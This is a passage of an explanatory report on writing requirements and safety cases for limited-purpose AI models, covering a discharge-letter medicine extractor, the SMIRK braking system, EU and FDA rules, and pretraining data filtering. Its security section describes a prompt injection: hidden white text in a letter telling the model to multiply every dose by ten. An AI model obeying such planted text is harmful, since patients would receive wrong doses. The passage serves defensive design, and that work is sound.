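| Wrong frequency | 1 in 5,000 | 90% | 1 in 500 |
| Missing medicine | 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Medicine that the patient should not take | 1 in 20,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 |

In this table, a missing medicine is no more harmful than a wrong dose, but its limit is stricter because omissions are harder to notice. Testers measure missing medicines as a share of all the medicines in the letters (recall), and the other errors as a share of the entries the model extracts (precision).

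Some drugs need their own limits. People with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. The pharmacists would probably put methotrexate on a short list of drugs for which a wrong frequency is as serious as a wrong drug.

The 90% catch rate is a domain assumption, possibly the weakest in the document. A pharmacist may start to skim after a month of correct entries. If the catch rate falls to 50%, a model at its error limit will lead to a wrong dose in 1 in 2,000 entries, five times what Clause 1 allows, even though the model is no worse. Clause 2 adds to the problem because it rewards quick checking.

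Berry doubts that anyone can give a simple yes or no on whether an AI system satisfies such a specification. For instance, a system might narrowly miss one threshold and beat all the others. The practices can at least decide how to handle such a case before the test, when nobody has a result to defend. They might write that any miss on Clause 4 blocks the model, but that the chief pharmacist may excuse a small miss on Clause 2.

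### Subgroups and data

Suppose 2% of the entries are for children, whose doses often depend on body weight. If the model gets 1 adult dose in 2,000 wrong and 1 child's dose in 40, its overall rate is

0.98 × 1/2,000 + 0.02 × 1/40 = 0.00099

which just satisfies Clause 4.

- Clause 5: The wrong-dose limit in Clause 4 also holds separately for children, for each of the three hospitals and for patients with more than ten medicines.

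Each group on this list makes the test larger, because showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 entries from that group, even if the model makes no mistakes. The practices should therefore name the groups where they have reason to expect more errors. They could also include the groups that an error would harm most, even if errors are no more common there.

Like the lift camera's photographs, the training letters are part of the specification. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues note in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification* that developers often collect training examples without a plan. This can leave a large gap between a real-world concept and the examples of it in the dataset. For instance, if the letters all come from July, they may never mention a flu vaccine.

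- Clause 6: The letters for training and testing come from all three hospitals and cover a full year. Two pharmacists label each letter independently under written rules, and a third settles their disagreements. The developers record the source, date and labellers of every letter, and no patient has letters in both the training set and the test set.

The labelling rules settle questions that a short clause cannot. If a doctor writes "prednisolone 30 mg, reduce by 5 mg each week", one labeller may record 30 mg and another may record the whole phrase. Either could work, but if both appear in the training data, the model's output will be inconsistent. The pharmacists who write the rules will find many of these cases only when they disagree about a real letter, so they should label a few hundred letters before they finalise the rules.

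The mix of training data should also reflect risk. The developers may want children's letters to make up a fifth of the training set, although they are only a fiftieth of the post, because errors in them are serious and the model needs enough examples to learn from. The test set for Clause 4 must still be a random sample of the post, or its error rate will not reflect the letters that hospitals send.

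The record of sources (the provenance of the data) lets developers find and remove faulty data. For example, if one hospital discovers that its software printed wrong doses for a week in March, the developers can remove that hospital's letters from that week.

### Robustness to named variations

A requirement that a model cope with slightly blurred scans should specify, as a number, how much blur counts as slight. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) found such numbers for image recognition by experiment. Their principle is that a change to an image should not affect a machine's decision if it does not affect a person's.

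They first needed a common scale for alterations as different as frost and poor focus. Their measure of visual change is 0 if people can't see the alteration or it improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 minus the score from an existing measure of how much visual information survives, so values near 1 mean little is left. They then used a checklist of hazards in machine vision to find alterations that could cause accidents, and chose eight, including frost, defocus blur, noise and changes in contrast.

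About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and said whether it contained a car. For each alteration, Hu and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures and collected five answers per picture, for 80,000 answers in all. They sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point where people did significantly worse than on the originals. That point was a visual change of 0.84 for frost but only 0.48 for color jitter, which shifts the colors at random.

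These thresholds lead to two kinds of requirement. The first requires a model to be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals, as long as the visual change is below the threshold. The second requires consistency, meaning that within a similar range, the model must give the same answer before and after the alteration about as reliably as it does when the alteration is tiny. An engineer can test consistency without knowing the right answers, which is useful when labels are expensive.

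None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some of the failures were tiny. With added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell by an estimated 0.0045, or less than half a percentage point, with a standard error of 0.0061. To pass, the estimated drop plus 1.645 standard errors had to be zero or less, but

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145.

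This test is so strict that a model whose true accuracy did not fall would still fail it about 95% of the time, because it passes only if it happens to do clearly better on the altered pictures. The result is therefore weaker evidence of unreliability than it seems. But other failures were substantial. On a set of small, low-resolution pictures, one classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. The classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method doesn't depend on how a model works.

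The thresholds themselves do not carry over to other kinds of pictures. For frost, the threshold on the low-resolution set was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The practices would have to run their own experiment, having pharmacists read letters at increasing levels of blur until they start to misread doses. A viewing time of a fifth of a second is a reasonable model of a driver's glance, but pharmacists should get as long as they like.

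- Clause 7: On scans with any level of blur below the point where pharmacists begin to misread doses, the model's wrong-dose rate stays below 1 in 500. Changing the patient's name or address, or adding text that has nothing to do with medicines, changes no entry.

The limit of 1 in 500 leaves a margin, which avoids the problem with the strict test. It is compatible with Clause 4 as long as most scans are clean. Human performance is still an imperfect standard here, because a pharmacist who can't tell whether the dose in a letter is 5 mg or 50 mg is aware of the doubt and phones the hospital. The model also needs some way to recognize an unclear dose and have it checked.

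### Out-of-scope inputs

The equivalent is the referral in Clause 3. The model should refer letters it cannot read and documents it was never meant to read, such as an X-ray report, but not so often that the pharmacists end up retyping most of the letters.

Clause 2 limits the share of letters the model can refer. Suppose typing a medicine takes 20 seconds and checking an entry takes 6. If the model refers a share q of the letters, the average time per medicine is 20q + 6(1 − q) seconds. Clause 2 allows 10 seconds, so q can be at most 4/14, or about 29%. The practices choose a lower limit because some checks will take longer than 6 seconds.

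- Clause 8: The model refers at most 1 in 5 letters from the operating domain. It refers at least 99 in 100 documents of each of these kinds: letters in other languages, handwritten letters, letters from other hospitals, letters about more than one patient, and documents that are not discharge letters.

The clause lists kinds of documents because nobody can draw a fair sample of everything outside the operating domain. Raji and colleagues raised the same difficulty about benchmarks that claim to cover everything. The last kind on the list is still very broad, so the testers will have to decide what to put in it. They could start with the post that the practices received by mistake over the past year.

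### Excluded capabilities and security

The requirements should exclude specific abilities that could harm somebody, and describe how each harm would come about. A requirement that the model be unable to do anything except extract medicines is impossible to test, because nobody can list everything else.

In this example, the training letters are the obvious source of harm. They contain names, addresses and diagnoses, and a model can memorise parts of its training data. If the practices keep copies of the model on dozens of computers, a thief could steal a copy and try to extract a patient's details from it.

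- Clause 9: The developers plant 100 invented patients' names in the training letters. A tester with a full copy of the model and ten working days recovers none of them.

The clause specifies the tester's access and time because testing whether "nobody can recover a name" could otherwise go on indefinitely. Passing shows that a determined attempt within those limits failed, but it does not prove that the real names are safe.

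Deciding whether to exclude other abilities is harder. As with the pharmacy chain's message sorter, software around a general-purpose model could discard every output that wasn't a passage from the letter, and this system could satisfy Clause 3 as well as a purpose-built model. If staff and outsiders can reach the model only through that software, the practices may reasonably decide that removing the other abilities is not worthwhile. A general-purpose model not trained on the practices' letters also cannot reveal them from memory, so it avoids the problem behind Clause 9 for the real letters.

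Security also covers text that an attacker might put into a letter, such as a line in white type telling the model to multiply every dose by ten. The second sentence of Clause 7 partly deals with this, but an attacker may write text about medicines, such as a false instruction to stop one. The model can't detect a well-made forgery, so the practices have to make sure that letters come from the hospitals. The document should also specify who may replace the model file and how the practices would notice if somebody else did.

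### Monitoring, retraining and withdrawal

Once the model is in use, every correction by a pharmacist provides test data without extra testing. In 20 working days, the practices process 16,000 entries. A model exactly at the limit in Clause 4 would get 16 doses wrong, and pharmacists who catch 90% of errors would correct about 14 of them. Such a model would rarely lead to more than 25 corrections by chance.

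A fall in corrections is harder to interpret, because either the model has improved or the pharmacists have stopped checking. The practices can find out which by planting errors. The software changes a few correct doses before the pharmacist sees them, records whether the pharmacist notices, and restores the correct doses afterwards. This adds a small risk, since a bug could leave a planted error in a patient's record.

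- Clause 10: The practices plant 200 wrong doses every 20 working days. They stop using the model and type the letters by hand if pharmacists catch fewer than 170 of these, or if they correct more than 25 other doses in the same period. They do the same when a hospital changes the layout of its letters, until the model has passed the tests on the new layout. A retrained model must pass every test again before use.

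The threshold of 170 out of 200 is 85%, slightly below the assumed 90%, so that an unlucky month doesn't stop the work. If the practices want to be able to withdraw the model, they must also keep enough staff to type 800 medicines a day. The cost of those staff is easy to forget when calculating the savings.

*Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 248 studies published between January 2010 and March 2020. It found many studies of testing and software quality but concluded that maintenance seemed neglected. Problems with data were the most frequent challenge.

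### How mature is the practice?

Several groups have surveyed the research with mapping studies, which collect and classify the publications in a field. In *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2022) narrowed 2,787 search results to 43 relevant studies. Many of the papers they discarded were about using AI to help with requirements, which is a different subject. About 90% of the 43 studies appeared between 2017 and 2021.

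Thirty of the studies included some empirical work, such as an experiment, a survey or a case study, and the other 13 proposed an idea without testing it. Ahmad and colleagues graded the quality of the studies but kept even the weak ones because there were so few. They found three frameworks for managing the requirements of an AI system as a whole. One, a method for dealing with ethical requirements, had not been evaluated.

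According to their abstract, most of the empirical studies concerned self-driving vehicles and the management of data requirements. But their introduction lists data requirements among the neglected subjects, so that part of the finding is hard to interpret. Because so many of the studies concerned vehicles, engineers have more published examples for a pedestrian detector than for a model that reads letters. One of the studies was medical, and it described the requirements for a surgical robot as a set of goals because its authors thought surgeons see their tasks that way.

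Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, included 126 studies published up to July 2023. The higher number reflects two more years of research and a different search, so it doesn't show that the field tripled. Most of the methods they found help engineers find out and analyse what people need. Writing the specification was among the most common challenges, along with explaining what a system does and closing the gap between machine-learning engineers and their systems' users. They also cite a concern that data scientists now often set the high-level requirements and may put data quality ahead of what users need. In the letter example, that could produce a clean dataset with no letters from the children's ward.

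In the talk *Origins of RE for AI*, Berry describes failing to get the developers of an AI system to provide a specification that could settle whether the system was correct. They specified only properties that every computer system has. This is one person's experience, but it fits the finding that specification is a common difficulty. A clause about response times or passwords would suit almost any software, but the wrong-dose limit in Clause 4 depends on what a dose is, how pharmacists work and how much harm an error does. Developers need the pharmacists' help to supply those facts.

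## What do regulated industries and the law already ask for?

Unlike the general practices that wanted a model for discharge letters, makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices have to persuade an outsider. Many do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets a stated claim. Engineers call it a safety case if the claim is about safety.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians". Evidence includes test results and inspection records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a score of 94% on test images supports a claim about a road only if the images resemble that road, so the argument must explain why they do.

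AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside the model's development. Each stage ends by producing part of the safety argument, and if a late stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one.

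*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency brake for a simulated car. Its developers published the code, the data and the complete safety case. Companies rarely publish this much, so SMIRK is a useful example, even though its developers warn against ever installing it in a real vehicle.

### From hazard to threshold

SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If the time is less than four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for pedestrians in the camera image and draws a box around each one it finds. A "safety cage" then checks whether the image resembles the training data. If it does, and the object still looks like a pedestrian on a collision course, SMIRK brakes at full power.

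AMLAS starts with scoping (Stage 1). Before choosing any metric, the developers describe the system and its surroundings, work out how the machine-learning component could contribute to a hazard, and assign the component its share of the safety requirements. SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately small: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

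SMIRK's top requirement is to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail by missing a pedestrian, which can easily kill somebody, although the driver can still brake. It can also fail by ghost braking, such as making an emergency stop for a traffic cone. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

In Stage 2, the developers translate these requirements into terms they can measure on the model's output. Hawkins and colleagues require limits on both performance and robustness for outputs that matter for safety. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph, for instance, is worse than misreading it as 30 mph. SMIRK's limits reflect the difference between its two hazards. The model may miss pedestrians within 50 metres in up to 7% of images, but may produce a false detection within 80 metres in only 0.1% of images. Its robustness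 requirements cover pedestrians of any size and appearance in any upright pose, so they exclude a person lying on the road.

The model must also identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an illustration in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in tests that it worked for SMIRK. A regulator could reasonably ask why 93% is enough. The letter model's limits had a stronger basis, because they followed from the errors that the practices would tolerate in patients' records.

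AMLAS also includes validating these requirements, usually through expert review or simulation. Reviewers from the partner organisations read SMIRK's requirements individually, then met to compare their findings. This inspection led to the requirements on size and appearance.

### Data and training

Stage 3 of AMLAS covers data. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that most machine-learning work assumes that somebody has already collected the data. Under AMLAS, developers first write requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the need for balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Men supplied 93.6% of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too.

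SMIRK's data requirements are specific. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and the box marking a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Scripts generated 4,928 scenes with eight pedestrian figures and 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones and cubes.

The developers divided these scenes into data for development, internal testing and final verification, with different human figures in each set. The network learned from two men and a woman. The verification data contained another woman, a child and a male construction worker.

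In Stage 4, the developers train the model, run the internal tests and record the reasons for their choices. For example, SMIRK's developers had to choose how confident the network must be before an object counts as a pedestrian. They set the threshold at 0.448, where the network just met the limit on false detections in the development data.

### Test results

Stage 5 verifies the model on data that had no influence on training. Every safety requirement needs at least one check, by testing or by mathematical proof. Engineers from Infotiv, a company that had no part in developing the network, tested SMIRK on 208,884 images.

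| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the top row are out of all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored about 96.3%. The network alone had too many false detections, and the safety cage fixed this. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement.

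The bottom row contradicts them. The written requirement allows 1% of five-image runs to contain two or more misses, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. With its safety cage, SMIRK scored 2.3%, so it passed the test but did not meet the requirement. Outsiders can notice this only because the developers published both documents.

The safety cage also had a drawback that the overall figures don't show. It raised the number of missed pedestrians from 4,255 to 7,017, and all 2,762 extra misses were within 50 metres. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of them, presumably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the development data. Each pedestrian appeared in the same set of scenes, so about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres show him. SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of these, above the 7% limit, but the limit applied only to all pedestrians together. Borg and colleagues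 did check children separately, and SMIRK passed that check.

In Stage 6, the developers put the model into the complete system and test the whole system. SMIRK started braking at the earliest possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, including the four with the construction worker. It also did not brake for the simple shapes in any of the 13 scenarios designed to provoke ghost braking, and it passed again when the testers varied the scenarios at random by up to 10%.

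The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. Both scenarios count as passes because the requirement is to start braking. In Zave and Jackson's terms, SMIRK's top requirement is a specification, because it describes what the machine does. A requirement about the world would be that the car does not hit people, and no software could have met that in the 20-metre scenario.

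AMLAS also includes a log of the errors that developers expect. SMIRK's log records that the network has trouble with distant children and that the safety cage is unreliable at close range. The developers switched the cage off for objects less than 10 metres away.

All these results come from a simulator where only scripted objects appear on the road, so SMIRK has never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a deer or a scarecrow. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report that even this minimal operating domain led to a large safety case. AMLAS prescribes 34 items of evidence and argument. A wider domain would presumably need more data and tests for many of them, which is one reason to keep a model's purpose narrow.

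### Claims about what a model cannot do

Some assurance cases depend on claims that a model cannot do something. Lee and colleagues call these claims capability-based and give the example of a model that cannot perform a particular harmful task. Other researchers have written a template for arguing that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks. The same kind of argument could help show that a limited-purpose model meets a requirement to lack a certain capability.

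The argument would be easy for SMIRK, because its network outputs boxes and confidence scores and so cannot write malicious code, whatever it has learned. A language model can output almost any text. Evidence that it lacks an ability comes mainly from tests in which people tried to elicit the ability and failed, and a more skilful tester might succeed. This is also true of a language model built for one task, unless the software around it restricts its output to a few labels.

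Lee and colleagues give further reasons why traditional safety cases don't suit general models well. Developers discover many of a general model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators often have no agreed right answers to compare its outputs with, so they argue that the model is no worse than what people use now. The owner of an application may also depend on a supplier who changes the model after the safety case is complete.

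### Cars and aircraft

Carmakers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera fails to detect a pedestrian. SMIRK's developers used SOTIF together with AMLAS. SOTIF was still a draft when they started, but ISO published it in 2022. It leaves out deliberate attacks, so SMIRK's developers gave security a low priority.

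ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard. As Borg and colleagues point out about SOTIF, such standards set high-level duties but leave each company to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is enough. SMIRK's 93% figure, for example, does not appear in any of them.

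Aviation is at an earlier stage. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a concept paper from EASA, the European aviation regulator, as the agency's first usable guidance on machine learning for safety-related uses. The guidance covers only "Level 1" systems, which assist a human. EASA calls its approach learning assurance: planned steps to find and correct errors in the data and training, so that the model meets its requirements and works on new inputs. A second version of the guidance in 2024 added systems that work in a team with a human, and EASA opened a consultation on formal rules in late 2025.

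The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing a joint standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. The standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, was still a draft in 2025.

These methods suit some kinds of model better than others. AMLAS focuses on offline supervised learning, in which developers finish training a model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. Hawkins and colleagues expect parts of their guidance to help with other kinds of learning, but a chat model that learned mostly by predicting the next word of unlabelled text is very different from their main case.

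### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers most industries and treats AI systems differently from general-purpose AI models. The rules for a system depend largely on its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider that advertises a system for sorting job applications therefore cannot avoid the rules for such systems by calling it a writing aid in the manual.

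Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is "high-risk" depends largely on its intended purpose. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams. Others are high-risk because they serve as a safety component in a product such as a lift or a toy, if that product needs an outside assessment. A camera that watches lift doors might well belong to this second group.

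The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs and documentation, arrange human oversight, and declare the system's accuracy. Their data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. These obligations resemble a requirements document for a limited-purpose model, but without the numbers, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the provider to justify one.

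These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So far, there is little experience of how authorities will judge whether a provider has met them.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider has separate duties, such as documenting the model and giving information to companies that build on it. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a rough test for which models count. A model meets the test if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

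A model that passes this test can still fall outside the definition if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission's examples include models for transcribing speech, playing chess and modelling the weather, even if their training took 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. A limited-purpose model can therefore be very large under European law. The duties for general-purpose models usually do not apply to a small language model trained below the threshold, however many tasks it attempts.

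The Act also allows for general models in specific applications. A company that changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to an employer that set up a chat assistant to rank job applicants. The employer would not need to remove unrelated abilities, such as writing poems, but it would need evidence about applicants and rankings, which the assistant's maker probably never collected.

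### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the longest public record of decisions about AI. It clears a medical device for an intended use, such as flagging a suspected bleed on a head scan so that a radiologist reads the scan sooner. In the usual route, called 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, which includes having the same intended use. When the FDA's list contained 1,247 AI devices, 96% had been cleared this way, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

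The maker's intention can even decide whether software is a medical device. Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026) explains the four conditions that exempt clinical decision support software. The maker must not intend it to analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments. The maker must intend it to display or analyse medical information, to support a health professional's decisions, and to let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA said it would ease enforcement for some software that gives a professional a single recommended diagnosis or treatment.

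A general chatbot fits this scheme badly. Many people ask chatbots about their symptoms, but a company that markets its chatbot as a general assistant has stated no medical purpose for the FDA to assess. If the company wanted clearance, it would have to specify the conditions, patients and decisions the chatbot was meant for, because "answers questions about health" would be far too broad to test. Khlaaf finds that general models lack such a description.

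A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA. It can instead submit a predetermined change control plan in advance, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission. The FDA issued guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024, and by 2025 about 10% of new AI clearances included one, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor.

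For a device that flags bleeds, a plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals as long as error rates stay within fixed limits. An equivalent plan for a chatbot is hard to imagine. Yang and colleagues found that a new version of a general model can change behaviours that nobody thought to specify, and a maker can't describe those changes in advance.

Makers can get a broad model cleared by dividing its use into specific, named uses. Aidoc (2026) announced in January that the FDA had cleared its software for flagging urgent findings on abdominal scans, which runs on a foundation model, a large model that can serve as the basis for many uses. The clearance covered 11 new indications, which Aidoc combined with three earlier ones. In the study that the FDA reviewed, the model flagged an average of 97% of cases across the new indications and correctly did not flag an average of 98%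 of scans without the condition in question.

Meeting a limit for each indication does not guarantee a good result for the whole product. If the 11 kinds of false alarm were independent, the share of healthy scans with at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20

or one in five. They probably overlap, so the true share is likely to be lower. Aidoc also says that its software gives about a tenth as many false alerts as the best products for single conditions. If that holds up, a broader model beat the narrower ones at their own tasks, which supports the case for general models. But it is the company's own comparison.

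### What the FDA has cleared

IntuitionLabs reports that the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, with the latest decision dated 29 June. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, counts 331 authorisations in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

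Most of these devices are for radiology. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common use was taking measurements from images, although its share had recently fallen. The list is therefore good evidence that a regulator can handle models that detect or measure something. Specialists can establish whether a scan shows a bleed, but there is no comparable way to mark a paragraph of advice.

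Clearance is also weaker evidence of benefit than it may seem. In *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, Shroff (2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Researchers had evaluated just three using outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Even a device that detects bleeds accurately doesn't help patients if the radiologist would have opened the scan just as quickly without it.

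Sources disagree about whether any authorised device uses a large language model. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) states that none did as of September 2026. But on 25 June 2026 UpDoc (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its software, which it describes as the first medical device software to use language models that communicate with patients. A note from the law firm McGuireWoods, *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), also calls it the first in its headline, but attributes that description to the company in its text. The sources may disagree because the FDA's list missed the device, since the search used to compile the list depends on the wording of public summaries. In July 2025 the FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that contain language models, which would make the question easier to settle.

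If UpDoc's account is right, the clearance shows how a language model can fit the existing rules. In the company's example, the software detects that the blood sugar of a patient with type 2 diabetes is drifting out of range. It adjusts the insulin dose within limits a physician has approved, orders a follow-up test and records what it did. Although the patient may be talking to a language model, the task has an intended use, a named condition and a permitted dose range.

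## How can a model be built with only the abilities it needs?

Under Clause 9 of the letter model's requirements document, a tester with a full copy of the model must fail to recover any of the planted names. Writing a clause that excludes an ability is much easier than building a model that satisfies it. Developers can limit what a model learns by training it only on examples of its task or by removing certain subjects from a broader collection of text. Or they can take a general-purpose model and try to keep only the part they need.

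*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) observes that the most competent system in any particular domain today is a general one, and that domain-specific models are usually fine-tuned general models. A programming assistant built this way also contains knowledge of Roman history and home cooking. The paper reports experiments on what makes it hard to build a narrow model that performs as well as a general one.

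### Training from scratch on task data

The most direct method is to train a network only on examples of the task, starting from random weights (the numbers that determine its output). This gives the best grounds for claiming that the model lacks other abilities, though the examples may still teach some. Rathi and Radford (2026) mention in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

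A network may fail to learn a narrow task from examples of that task alone. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Each input starts with a few switches, and each switch has its own fixed group of positions among the bits that follow. The groups never overlap, and the network has to discover them from examples. The right answer is the parity of the group whose switch is on, or of all the groups combined if several switches are on.

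Suppose the bits after the switches are 101100110. One switch's group is positions 1, 4 and 8, which all hold 1, so its parity is 1. Another switch's group is positions 2, 3 and 9, which hold 0, 1 and 0, so its parity is also 1. With both switches on, the six positions contain four ones, so the answer is 0.

The main experiment used four switches, 64 further bits and four positions in each group. In the hard task, all four switches are on and the answer depends on 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the hard task and the four single-switch tasks, and 27 of them learned the hard task within 2 billion examples, usually within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the hard task alone. None of these learned it within 2 billion examples, although they had seen about five times as many examples of it as the networks trained on the mix.

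Parity is hard to learn because it gives no partial credit. A network that has found 15 of the right 16 positions still guesses correctly only half the time. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. The single-switch tasks let a network find the positions four at a time, and the hard task is then only

p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ p₃ ⊕ p₄

which is the parity of four parities that the network can already compute. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one layer of neurons computes the four parities and the next layer combines them. Networks with a single hidden layer did do worse: 19 of 40 learned the hard task, and much more slowly. But even these learned faster from the mix than from the hard task alone, so the explanation is incomplete.

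They call the task fairly contrived and point out that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that some narrow skills can require broader training, but not how many real ones do. The training that helped was also only modestly broader, because every extra task was a component of the hard one. By analogy, the letter model might need plenty of ordinary English to learn what "stop the ramipril for two weeks" means, but it could probably do without poetry.

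### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers who need broad training can still leave out one subject by filtering the pretraining data. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers define the unwanted subject, build a program that recognises it, run the program over every document, and train a new model on what remains.

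O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used facts from virology and related fields that experts had chosen for a public test. With the help of a language model, they compiled a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. Their strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a trial, the blocklist caught about 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept about half of them. Even the most elaborate filter increased training compute by less than 1%.

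The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some with the filters and some without. Each question on the excluded subject had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Excluded subject, multiple choice | Excluded subject, each answer scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
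|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering did little harm to other abilities. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, though some of that loss may be intended because MMLU includes virology questions. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading comprehension test and is probably not a benefit of filtering. The models were weak for their size, so the result is limited evidence of how much filtering would harm a state-of-the-art model.

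O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the filtering would remain effective by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific papers about the excluded subject. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

This is not much in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect the data to be the obstacle, because the papers and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce.

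That obstacle disappears if the excluded data are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which predict missing parts of protein sequences, after removing all viral proteins from a public database. These models were already specialised, and the filtering removed part of their one domain. In the largest, with 3 billion parameters, filtering clearly worsened predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins but left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored the lost performance for at most about $80. Larger models lost more through filtering and cost more to restore, so the protection may grow with size, although it was very weak in these models.

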